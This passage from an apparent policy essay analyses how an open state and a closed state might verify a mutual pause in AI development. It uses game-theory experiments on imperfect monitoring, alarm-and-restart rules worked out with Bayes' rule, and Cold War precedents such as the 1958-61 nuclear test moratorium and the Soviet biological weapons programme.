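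Who sees the signs might matter too. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) compared three versions of a game with 206 people at New York University. In the first, players saw each other's moves perfectly. In the second, each move produced a signal that was right 90 per cent of the time, and both players saw both signals. In the third, each player saw only the signal about the other. After some practice, players cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with perfect information, 58 per cent with shared signals and 46 per cent with private ones. Only the difference between perfect information and shared signals was statistically significant.

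People changed how they played to cope with noise. After cooperating and receiving a bad signal, players cooperated again 41 per cent of the time with perfect information, 55 per cent with shared signals and 47 per cent with private ones. With private signals, about a fifth of players seemed to keep a running tally within limits, adding a point for each good signal, subtracting one for each bad signal, and cooperating while the tally was not negative. The published version, by Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), confirms that people use more complex and lenient strategies when they see each other's actions imperfectly.

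That is fairly encouraging for a pause, though shared signals may have an advantage only in some cases. *Private Monitoring Revisited*, a later experiment with several sets of payoffs, finds that shared signals produce more cooperation than private ones only when cooperating is costly and brings little benefit.

Talking helps more consistently. In an experiment reported by Fehrler, an economist at the University of Konstanz, communication made players more lenient and forgiving, and they told each other what they had privately seen. When the signals were noisy, cooperation stayed stable only if players could talk before every round, not just once at the start. This counts against signing an agreement and then leaving each side to watch in silence.

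Punishment has worked less well when information is poor. *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2012) studied groups whose members could contribute to a common fund. It found that letting members punish each other based on noisy information left them with less money on average than having no punishment, even in the long run. Severe punishment left them about as well off as no punishment. *Self governance in noisy social dilemmas* (Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni, 2017) let people pay for better information before deciding whether to punish. Most did so when the price was modest, and those who didn't rarely punished anyone.

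All of these experiments give the players equally good views of each other. No published experiment appears to test a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both players can cheat but only one is hard to see. The closest is Goeschl and Jarke's trust game, in which one player decides whether to trust another and may not find out whether the other honoured that trust. People trusted about as often whether or not they could see the response, and they mostly didn't check when checking cost money. The hidden player ended up with a larger share of the gains.

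The visible player in that game can't cheat, so the game can't show what a pair like A and B would do. Nobody has tested whether the player with the poor view gives up first, whether people blame a hidden partner more for the same number of bad signs, or whether a hidden partner exploits its position. The stakes are also much lower than in a pause, where a government that misreads a breakout may not get a second chance. A betrayed student loses a few cents and usually plays another round.

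### What to do when a sign appears

The two sides should agree before the pause on what will count as a suspicious sign and what will follow from it. Daley wants the parties to an AI agreement to define a significant breach and its consequences in advance. They also have to decide how large a hidden training run the system must be able to detect, how reliably, and how fast. They should also consider how often an honest party would set off each alarm. A could partly measure this by running its tests on its own data centres, where it knows what the chips are doing, and counting the false alarms. The count would be better than a guess, though B's data centres may behave differently.

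When an alarm goes off, A should tell B at once and ask for an explanation, then for access if that doesn't settle the matter. Suppose an honest B can clear itself nine times out of ten, and a cheating B can falsely clear itself one time in five. The table compares three rules for restarting, using the alarm that a cheating B triggers 45 per cent of the time and an honest B 10 per cent.

| A restarts after | If B is cheating | If B is honest | A's belief that B is cheating when it restarts | B's payoff from complying | B's payoff from cheating |
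| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One alarm | 45% | 10% | 66% | 2.35 | 2.21 |
| Two independent alarms | 20% | 1% | 90% | 2.49 | 2.75 |
| One alarm that B fails to explain | 36% | 1% | 94% | 2.49 | 2.41 |

Restarting after one alarm deters B, but at that point A's belief is 66 per cent, and A should prefer to keep the pause. B may therefore doubt that A would restart, unless both sides treat the alarm as an agreed signal to race, as firms in a cartel do. Waiting for two alarms solves this problem but does not deter B. Only the rule that gives B a chance to explain both deters B and gives A reason to follow it.

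The rule passes narrowly, and only if the answer comes quickly. Time spent checking and restarting shortens the 12-month response window. With these numbers, the rule stops deterring B if checking and restarting take more than about a month and a half in total. An explanation should therefore come within days, and access within two or three weeks.

The agreement should also define carefully what counts as a failure to explain. An honest B may refuse access to protect other secrets, as Iraq did. If an honest B would refuse half the time, a refusal would leave A's belief at 76 per cent, just below the level that would justify restarting. The agreement should therefore list several acceptable ways for B to clear itself, such as power readings, a visit by a neutral inspector or a temporary shutdown of the site. An honest B could probably accept at least one of them, so refusing them all would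 be much stronger evidence against B than refusing a search.

A may also have evidence that it can't show without exposing a spy or a satellite's abilities. The agreement could allow each side to make a few requests a year without giving reasons. Because the number would be limited, A would have to save them for the signs it took most seriously.

There should be intermediate steps between asking and racing. Daley suggests closer inspection and suspending access to each other's markets. A could also withhold part of any payment it had promised B. These measures are easy to reverse if B turns out to be innocent, but they don't stop a breakout. If a penalty after an alarm were A's only response, it would have to lower B's payoff by about 2.0 to deter B, which is more than the 1.5 difference between a joint pause and a joint race. The smaller steps help A gain time and information, and they depend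 on a believable threat to restart.

A has to stay ready to restart, because in Gan's model even a month or two of delay ends cooperation much sooner. A should keep its research teams together, maintain its training software and know which chips it would move from customer work. It should tell B about these preparations and allow B to make the same ones. Otherwise, each will eventually discover the other's plans and assume the worst. Being able to restart in a week would also give A more time to hear B's explanation.

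If A does restart, the two sides could agree to stop again after a fixed term of, say, two months, once B had let inspectors in. The idea comes from the cartel's limited price wars. It is the least certain part of the procedure because neither side could undo what it had learned in the meantime.

### Officials who explain evidence away or exaggerate it

A procedure like this still depends on the people who read the signs, and some of them will want a particular answer. Those who negotiated the pause have reason to find an innocent explanation, and so does a minister who promised voters that it would hold. A laboratory losing money during the pause has reason to see cheating. In the late 1950s, fear of a missile gap led American officials to greatly overestimate how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The AI Futures Project says its own plan could fail if regulators are too deferential to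 the companies they oversee.

Officials can do this without lying. An honest B triggers the alarm 10 per cent of the time. An official who believes the figure is 20 per cent will conclude that there is a 49 per cent chance B is cheating, and one who believes it is 2 per cent will conclude that the chance is 91 per cent. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same alarm. If the two sides have measured the rate beforehand, neither official can choose a convenient figure afterwards.

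A country could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavity. Daley, drawing on a history by the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, notes that the method was real but its practical value uncertain. In the debate over a test ban, opponents assumed that the cavity would work well, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig one and keep it secret. Daley proposes testing such claims before they become political, with agreed assumptions about what a cheat could do, disclosed funding, independent repetition and published ranges of uncertainty. He concedes that this would not remove the politics, and it would fail if either side distrusted the panel running the tests.

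A shared panel might also judge individual alarms. *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2015) reports that groups cooperated and earned more when a majority had to approve each punishment, mainly because people could no longer punish out of spite. Two rivals can't form a majority, so the panel would need neutral members. No great power would let such a panel forbid it to restart, but an official who wanted to act on a weak sign would have to explain why the panel had found it weak.

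Dismissing evidence is harder to correct, because outsiders may never hear of an alarm that an official has dismissed. If A's officials dismissed one in three alarms, the chance of A restarting when B cheats would fall from 36 to 24 per cent, and B would do better by cheating. A should therefore request an explanation automatically once a sign passes the agreed threshold, without anyone having to decide that B is probably guilty. An unnecessary request would take both sides a few days of work, but an unnecessary restart could end the pause, so people who have seen B's reply should decide whether to restart.

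## Comparing with past halts between open and closed states

The Cold War provides the best record of how an open state and a closed one handle a halt. The United States was in A's position and the Soviet Union in B's. The Soviet Union could follow American weapons programmes through newspapers and congressional hearings, while the United States had to rely on aircraft, seismometers, a few spies and, from 1960, satellites. Four episodes show what each side could see, who gained from secrecy, what the open side believed, and what changed the outcome.

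### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, the closed state, moved first, announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did too (CNA, *Working with the Adversary*, 2023). The United States first wanted to know whether anyone could police a ban. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did too.

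Both sides hurried to test before the deadline. Nuclear Weapon Archive counts 34 Soviet tests in 1958, about twice as many as the year before, despite the halt announced in March. The United States stopped on 31 October, and the Soviet Union followed after two more tests in November.

Nobody built the control posts, so each side watched the other with its own instruments. In the summer of 1961 President Kennedy asked a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky what those instruments had shown. The Office of the Historian's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing* says the panel did not know whether the Soviet Union had tested in secret. It had noticed some suspicious activity, but other technical work could explain it equally well. Washington had learned very little from more than two and a half quiet years, which is much the same result that Bayes' rule predicts when monitoring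 is weak.

The panel thought that three or four years of extensive secret testing could give the Soviet Union the better weapons, but it saw no urgent technical reason for the United States to resume. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council* records that on 8 August Panofsky said a party determined to conceal its tests could always succeed with enough effort. Kennedy replied that the United States should clearly resume testing fairly soon. He said he would have to stress the panel's findings "if we cannot prove that the Soviet Union is not testing".

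The secret Soviet underground testing programme that worried Washington apparently did not exist. The records show no Soviet tests in 1959 or 1960. *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program*, which draws on official Russian figures, dates the first underground test at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site for such tests, to October 1961. The official list mostly leaves out experiments equivalent to less than a tonne of explosive, so very small ones remain possible.

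The Soviet Union ended the moratorium openly. Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists on 10 July 1961 that tests would resume in the autumn, according to *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021). American intelligence learned of the public announcement only shortly before Moscow broadcast it on 30 August, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The first test came two days later, and there were 59 by the end of the year, including the largest explosion anyone has ever set off.

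Secrecy gave the Soviet Union time to prepare. The United States, which had taken apart much of its testing infrastructure, managed an underground test in mid-September but did not test in the atmosphere until the following spring.

Accounts of Khrushchev's motives differ. He wrote in his memoirs that the scientists and the military had pressed him, though at least one leading scientist had argued against it. Wellerstein thinks the real causes were the Berlin crisis and a wish to look tough to a new president. The Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61, September 7* (1961), an American assessment written that week, gives weight to both explanations. It adds that in the spring Soviet leaders had probably expected the Americans to resume testing first.

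Soviet leaders had good reason to expect the United States to resume nuclear testing. Panofsky's panel complained that press statements about resuming tests had revealed a great deal to Moscow about American programmes. American openness let Soviet leaders see that Washington was losing confidence in the moratorium. In an assurance game, each side holds back only if it expects the other to do the same, so this gave them less reason to keep to it.

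The open side also had a secret. In 1959 the Los Alamos laboratory discovered that some weapons already in service might produce a nuclear explosion if their conventional explosives went off in an accident. To investigate without a full test, it proposed experiments with so little nuclear material that they would release almost no nuclear energy. Eisenhower approved them and ruled that they were not weapon tests. Thorn and Westervelt (1987) say in *Hydronuclear Experiments* that Los Alamos conducted 35 of them underground, and that the largest released nuclear energy equal to the energy of 0.4 pounds of explosive. Hardly anyone outside the laboratory noticed the experiments for more than a decade.

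These safety experiments fixed a real danger, but they also kept a design team together and restored some of the skills that Los Alamos needed when full testing resumed. An AI pause that permits safety research would have the same side effect. It was also unclear at the time what counted as a test. Khrushchev told an American envoy that everything depended on what one meant by testing, and Kennedy authorised laboratory tests of up to one ton on the day of the August meeting.

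### Three inspections or seven

When negotiators tried to turn the halt into a treaty, they disagreed about how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The visits were meant to cover cases where seismometers couldn't tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States first wanted up to 20 a year. By the end of 1962 it was asking for eight to ten, and in early 1963 it offered seven, on conditions its delegate explained at the Geneva conference (ENDC record). The Soviet Union had once suggested three, rejected all inspections in late 1961, and then returned to two or three.

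In December 1962 the Soviet ambassador in Washington said that only the number of inspections was unresolved, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, December 28, between Dobrynin and Harriman* (1962). But the two governments disagreed about what had been offered. Khrushchev believed the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said Washington might accept two to four inspections. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. Dean (1963) says the same in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, although his Soviet counterpart recalled him speaking earlier of a "small" number. Khrushchev may well have thought he had already met the American demand.

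Kennedy's advisers estimated about 60 suspicious events a year, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought six inspections, or eight to ten, would be enough to rule out a significant test. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) also records the dissent of John McCone, the CIA director, who believed the Soviet Union could carry out a useful series of tests undetected at scattered sites.

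As a rough calculation, if five of the 60 events were secret tests, and inspectors chose events at random and always recognised a test, three inspections would have had a 23 per cent chance of catching at least one, and seven would have had a 47 per cent chance. In the running example, whose payoffs differ from those of 1963, the chance of detection has to be at least 32 per cent to deter cheating. By that standard, seven inspections would have been enough and three would not. But if a useful series took ten tests, three inspections would have had a 43 per cent chance, and the Soviet offer might have been adequate.

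Dean objected that with only two or three visits a year, the United States would never dare use the last one, and after the first it would face a long debate about whether to use another. If inspectors always kept one visit in reserve, the chances of catching a series of five tests would fall to 16 and 42 per cent. A would face the same problem under any agreement that gave it a few challenge inspections a year.

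American secrecy made the deadlock worse. After its last tests in 1958, the US Air Force concluded that small earthquakes in the Soviet Union were much more common than the Geneva scientists had thought, and that a ban would therefore need more inspections. Soviet negotiators treated the new data as a diversion, and Soviet scientists rightly objected to it. The Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of earthquakes, but Burr and Montford explain that the work was so classified that nobody found the mistake for several years.

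Khrushchev told the British ambassador that inspection was a way to bring in spies. In his memoirs he wrote that he also opposed it because inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Coe and Vaynman similarly assume in their model that the closed side refuses monitoring to protect its position in a conflict rather than to hide an arms programme.

The deadlock ended when negotiators left out the tests that were hard to detect. The treaty signed on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could monitor from outside, but allowed underground tests. It greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, because the superpowers tested underground instead. A pause that covered only the largest and most visible training runs could have a similar result.

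### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without asking for anything in return. His advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that poorer countries could easily copy them. A convention against developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

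The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its programme. Much of the research took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s. The programme as a whole came to employ tens of thousands of people.

The West learned of the Soviet biological weapons program partly through an accident. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Émigré newspapers reported an outbreak within months, and in March 1980 the US government asked for an explanation. Soviet officials said that people had eaten infected meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons, found the meat story plausible for years. In the early 1990s he led a team that mapped where the victims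 had been and found that most were in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. By then President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was to blame.

It took even longer for an insider to reveal the whole programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention came into force. A secret AI project would also depend on its staff keeping quiet, but the Soviet Union managed that with far more people.

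The United States renounced biological weapons openly. It announced the decision, destroyed its stocks and turned part of its main laboratory over to cancer research. Soviet officials still did not believe it. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director and later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues thought the Americans had just hidden their programme better. He changed his mind when he toured the old American sites in December 1991.

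Historians disagree about how much this belief mattered. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, argued that American intelligence encouraged it by using double agents to pass Moscow false reports of a continuing American programme. Other accounts put more weight on Soviet scientists who told the leadership that genetic engineering would make new weapons possible, and on a military that wanted those weapons whatever the Americans did. Both explanations may be true, since officials who want a programme have a strong motive to believe that the other side has one.

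The United States committed one small violation, which a Senate committee revealed in 1975. The CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order. An open system had exposed its own breach within a few years, but suspicious Soviet officials could just as easily have taken the news as confirmation that the Americans were cheating.

The Soviet Union's gains are hard to identify. It had weapons that its rival lacked, but nuclear deterrence still worked, and the Soviet Union never found a use for them that changed the balance of power. The United States never threatened to restart its own programme, even after Sverdlovsk. In Gan's terms, the Soviet Union faced a low detection rate and no response. The Soviet programme began to shrink only after defectors had exposed it and American and British leaders had pressed Mikhail Gorbachev. Yeltsin formally banned it in 1992.

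Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention but failed. Daley attributes the failure partly to the technology and partly to ordinary disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

### The missile gap

The missile gap shows that an open state may overestimate what a closed one is doing when the closed state does less than it claims. It was not a halt, because neither side had promised to stop building missiles.

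After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence warned that the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Khrushchev's boasts encouraged such fears. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing Soviet territory since 1956 and had found almost no missile bases, but they had covered only a small part of the country. Analysts who expected hundreds of missiles could reasonably argue that the bases were in areas the planes had not photographed.

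Satellites changed that. The first successful film capsule, recovered in August 1960, covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. In June 1961 the main American estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. By September, with more photographs and reports from a spy in Moscow, it had dropped to between 10 and 25, still well above the true figure of about four. As Wellerstein says, the Soviet Union had tested its first intercontinental missiles but deployed hardly any, and it was far behind in nuclear weapons overall.

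The United States did not scale back its missile programme when evidence showed that the Soviet Union had fewer missiles than feared. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and in his first months in office he sped up the building of land-based and submarine-launched missiles. In October 1961 one of his officials announced that the United States was well ahead, but the programme continued, and by the late 1960s it had produced 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines.

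Historians still argue about why. Some emphasise lingering fear from Sputnik and the long lead times of weapons already on order. Others point to the Air Force, which wanted many more missiles, and to Congress. McNamara reportedly believed that he could not win approval for a force of fewer than 1,000.

Secrecy gave Khrushchev a few years of exaggerated prestige, and then he faced a much larger American arsenal. Once the Americans knew how few missiles he had, he needed a quick way to threaten them. Wellerstein sees this as one reason he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. Other historians think protecting Cuba from an American invasion mattered at least as much.

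### The Soviet test halt of 1985 to 1987

On 6 August 1985, the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. Gorbachev had set the halt to expire at the end of the year but extended it several times. The Soviets conducted 14 tests at Semipalatinsk in 1984 and none in 1986.

In May 1986 the closed side took a new step when the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, that each country's scientists could set up seismometers near the other's main test site. By July, American seismologists were working near the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. The US government had not arranged the monitoring and did not particularly want it.

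The United States kept testing and set off more than 20 explosions during the Soviet halt. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after the first American test of that year, as it had warned it would. It carried out 16 tests at Semipalatinsk in the rest of 1987, twice as many as in 1985.

Americans could see the Soviet halt in testing, but the Reagan administration had other reasons not to join it. Gallagher explains in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that the administration saw aggressive and untrustworthy Soviet leaders as the main danger, and wanted American superiority rather than stability. With those aims, it had little reason to stop testing even if it was sure that the Soviet Union had. Its officials also objected that a ban would be hard to verify and that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable.

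Gorbachev's motives are disputed too. Many American officials dismissed the halt as propaganda because it came just after a round of Soviet tests. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives more credit to Soviet and American scientists, who persuaded Gorbachev that restraint and openness would serve Soviet interests. Gorbachev held off testing for 18 months over his own military's objections, which suggests that he wanted more than publicity.

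The Soviet halt put pressure on the United States. Fieldhouse and Norris, in *Nuclear explosions*, describe growing demands at home and abroad for it to stop testing or return to negotiations. Talks began in November 1987, and in 1988 each government measured an explosion at the other's site. This work helped bring older limits on the size of tests into force in 1990. The United States stopped testing in 1992, after another Soviet halt in 1991 and the dissolution of the Soviet Union.

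Later records show how well outsiders could have detected violations of these halts. Western networks missed or poorly recorded 61 of the 340 underground tests at Semipalatinsk, according to *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program*. None of the 61 took place during the halt. Most were small, and more than a dozen were hidden by a second explosion at almost the same moment. A complete halt to testing removes that kind of cover, but an AI pause would leave plenty of it because the same data centres would still be serving customers.

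Outsiders also mistook other events for nuclear tests. One reference book listed 38 Soviet nuclear explosions that were not nuclear, and most or all of them were probably chemical blasts. Suspicion continued after the Cold War. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear threats, says there were false accusations of cheating during the later moratorium, including one by the United States against Russia in 1997. The head of Russia's nuclear agency also accused the United States of testing in secret.

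### How far the cases fit the models

| Case | What each side could see | Who gained from secrecy | What the open side believed | What changed the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61, and talks to 1963 | Moscow saw the American debate; Washington could miss small underground tests | The Soviet Union, by preparing to resume | That secret tests were possible and it could not rule them out | Berlin and military pressure ended the halt; a narrower treaty avoided inspections |
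| Biological weapons, 1969–92 | The American halt was public; the Soviet programme was hidden | The Soviet Union, but with little use for what it built | Mostly that the Soviet Union complied, then growing suspicion after 1979 | Defectors, diplomatic pressure and the Soviet collapse |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | American forces were fairly visible; Soviet missiles were not until 1960 | Khrushchev, briefly | That the Soviet Union was far ahead | Satellites corrected the estimate but did not stop the build-up |
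| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | Both sides could see most tests; Americans had instruments in Kazakhstan | Nobody obviously | That the halt was real but no reason to stop | American refusal ended it; later talks and the end of the Cold War revived it |

The biological case fits Gan's calculation best. Detection was slow, the other side did not threaten to respond, and the hidden side cheated. It is also consistent with the point that making A more visible does not deter B. But the test moratorium shows that B doesn't always cheat when it can. For almost three years the Soviet Union could have tested underground with a good chance of escaping detection, and it apparently never did. Perhaps small secret tests were worth too little, or it lacked the experience to carry them out. Washington could not have inferred from a low detection rate whether the Soviet Union was cheating.

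Gan's model also leaves out how that moratorium ended. The Soviet Union prepared quietly and then broke the halt in public, when it was ready to test and its rival was not. Better detection of secret tests would not have helped. An AI pause would therefore need a way to notice preparations to restart.

The record on stopping first is discouraging. When the Soviet Union halted nuclear testing in 1958, the United States took seven months to follow, and by then the Soviet Union had started testing again. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons convention but cheated, and the United States ignored the Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1985. The 1985 case fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, which allows for a rival that never stops. The biological case is a greater problem for the argument that the transparent party should stop first, because Soviet officials saw the United States halt its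 biological weapons program and thought it was a trick.

The cases support the worry that opacity preserves mistrust, though in different ways. Before 1961, years in which nothing was detected did not reassure Washington. Photographs showing no missiles did not reassure it either until the satellites had covered enough ground. Missile estimates then fell within months, roughly as Bayes' rule predicts. But spending hardly changed, so better evidence about B may not stop A from racing if people in A have other reasons to race.

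Four cases can't establish how often any of this happens. They all involve the same two governments, and they aren't independent, because officials who distrusted Moscow over one weapon carried that distrust to the next. They are also here because they are famous and well documented. A quiet halt that both sides kept would leave fewer books and archives, and secret cheating enters the record only if somebody exposes it. CNA studied failures alongside successes for this reason, and a different set of cases could lead to different conclusions. For instance, the American halt of 1992 makes stopping first look more promising than the case of 1985 does.

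The bigger difference may be how much advantage a lead gives. Panofsky's panel thought that secret testing would take three or four years to produce an advantage, and even then both countries would have had enough weapons to destroy each other. The Soviet Union ran a forbidden biological programme for more than 15 years without gaining a decisive advantage from it. In both cases, a side could discover cheating late without falling decisively behind. In Gan's example, A has 12 months to find out, and less as the pause goes on. Daley therefore treats nuclear history as a guide to verification methods but not to strategy. Some nuclear agreements rested on each side accepting that it could not escape the other's weapons, and an AI race that might end in a lasting monopoly offers no such basis for restraint.

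Testing a nuclear weapon also differs from training a model. An underground explosion lasts an instant and sends a signal through the earth that foreign instruments can record. Training gives off no such signal, but it can go on for months in a building full of chips, so inspectors with access would have much longer to notice it. Engineers run a nuclear test mainly to learn whether a design works, and they still have to build the weapons. A training run produces the model, which its owner can copy at once. As Daley points out, if A finds a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied, A gets information about the run but no advance warning.

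To an outside observer, a hidden training run looks more like the Soviet biological weapons programme than a nuclear test. It uses equipment with many legitimate purposes, can sit inside a civilian organisation, and need not produce anything a distant sensor would detect. Seismologists could improve their monitoring of Soviet nuclear tests from outside the country, but it took a fatal accident and people who had worked inside the biological weapons programme to expose it.
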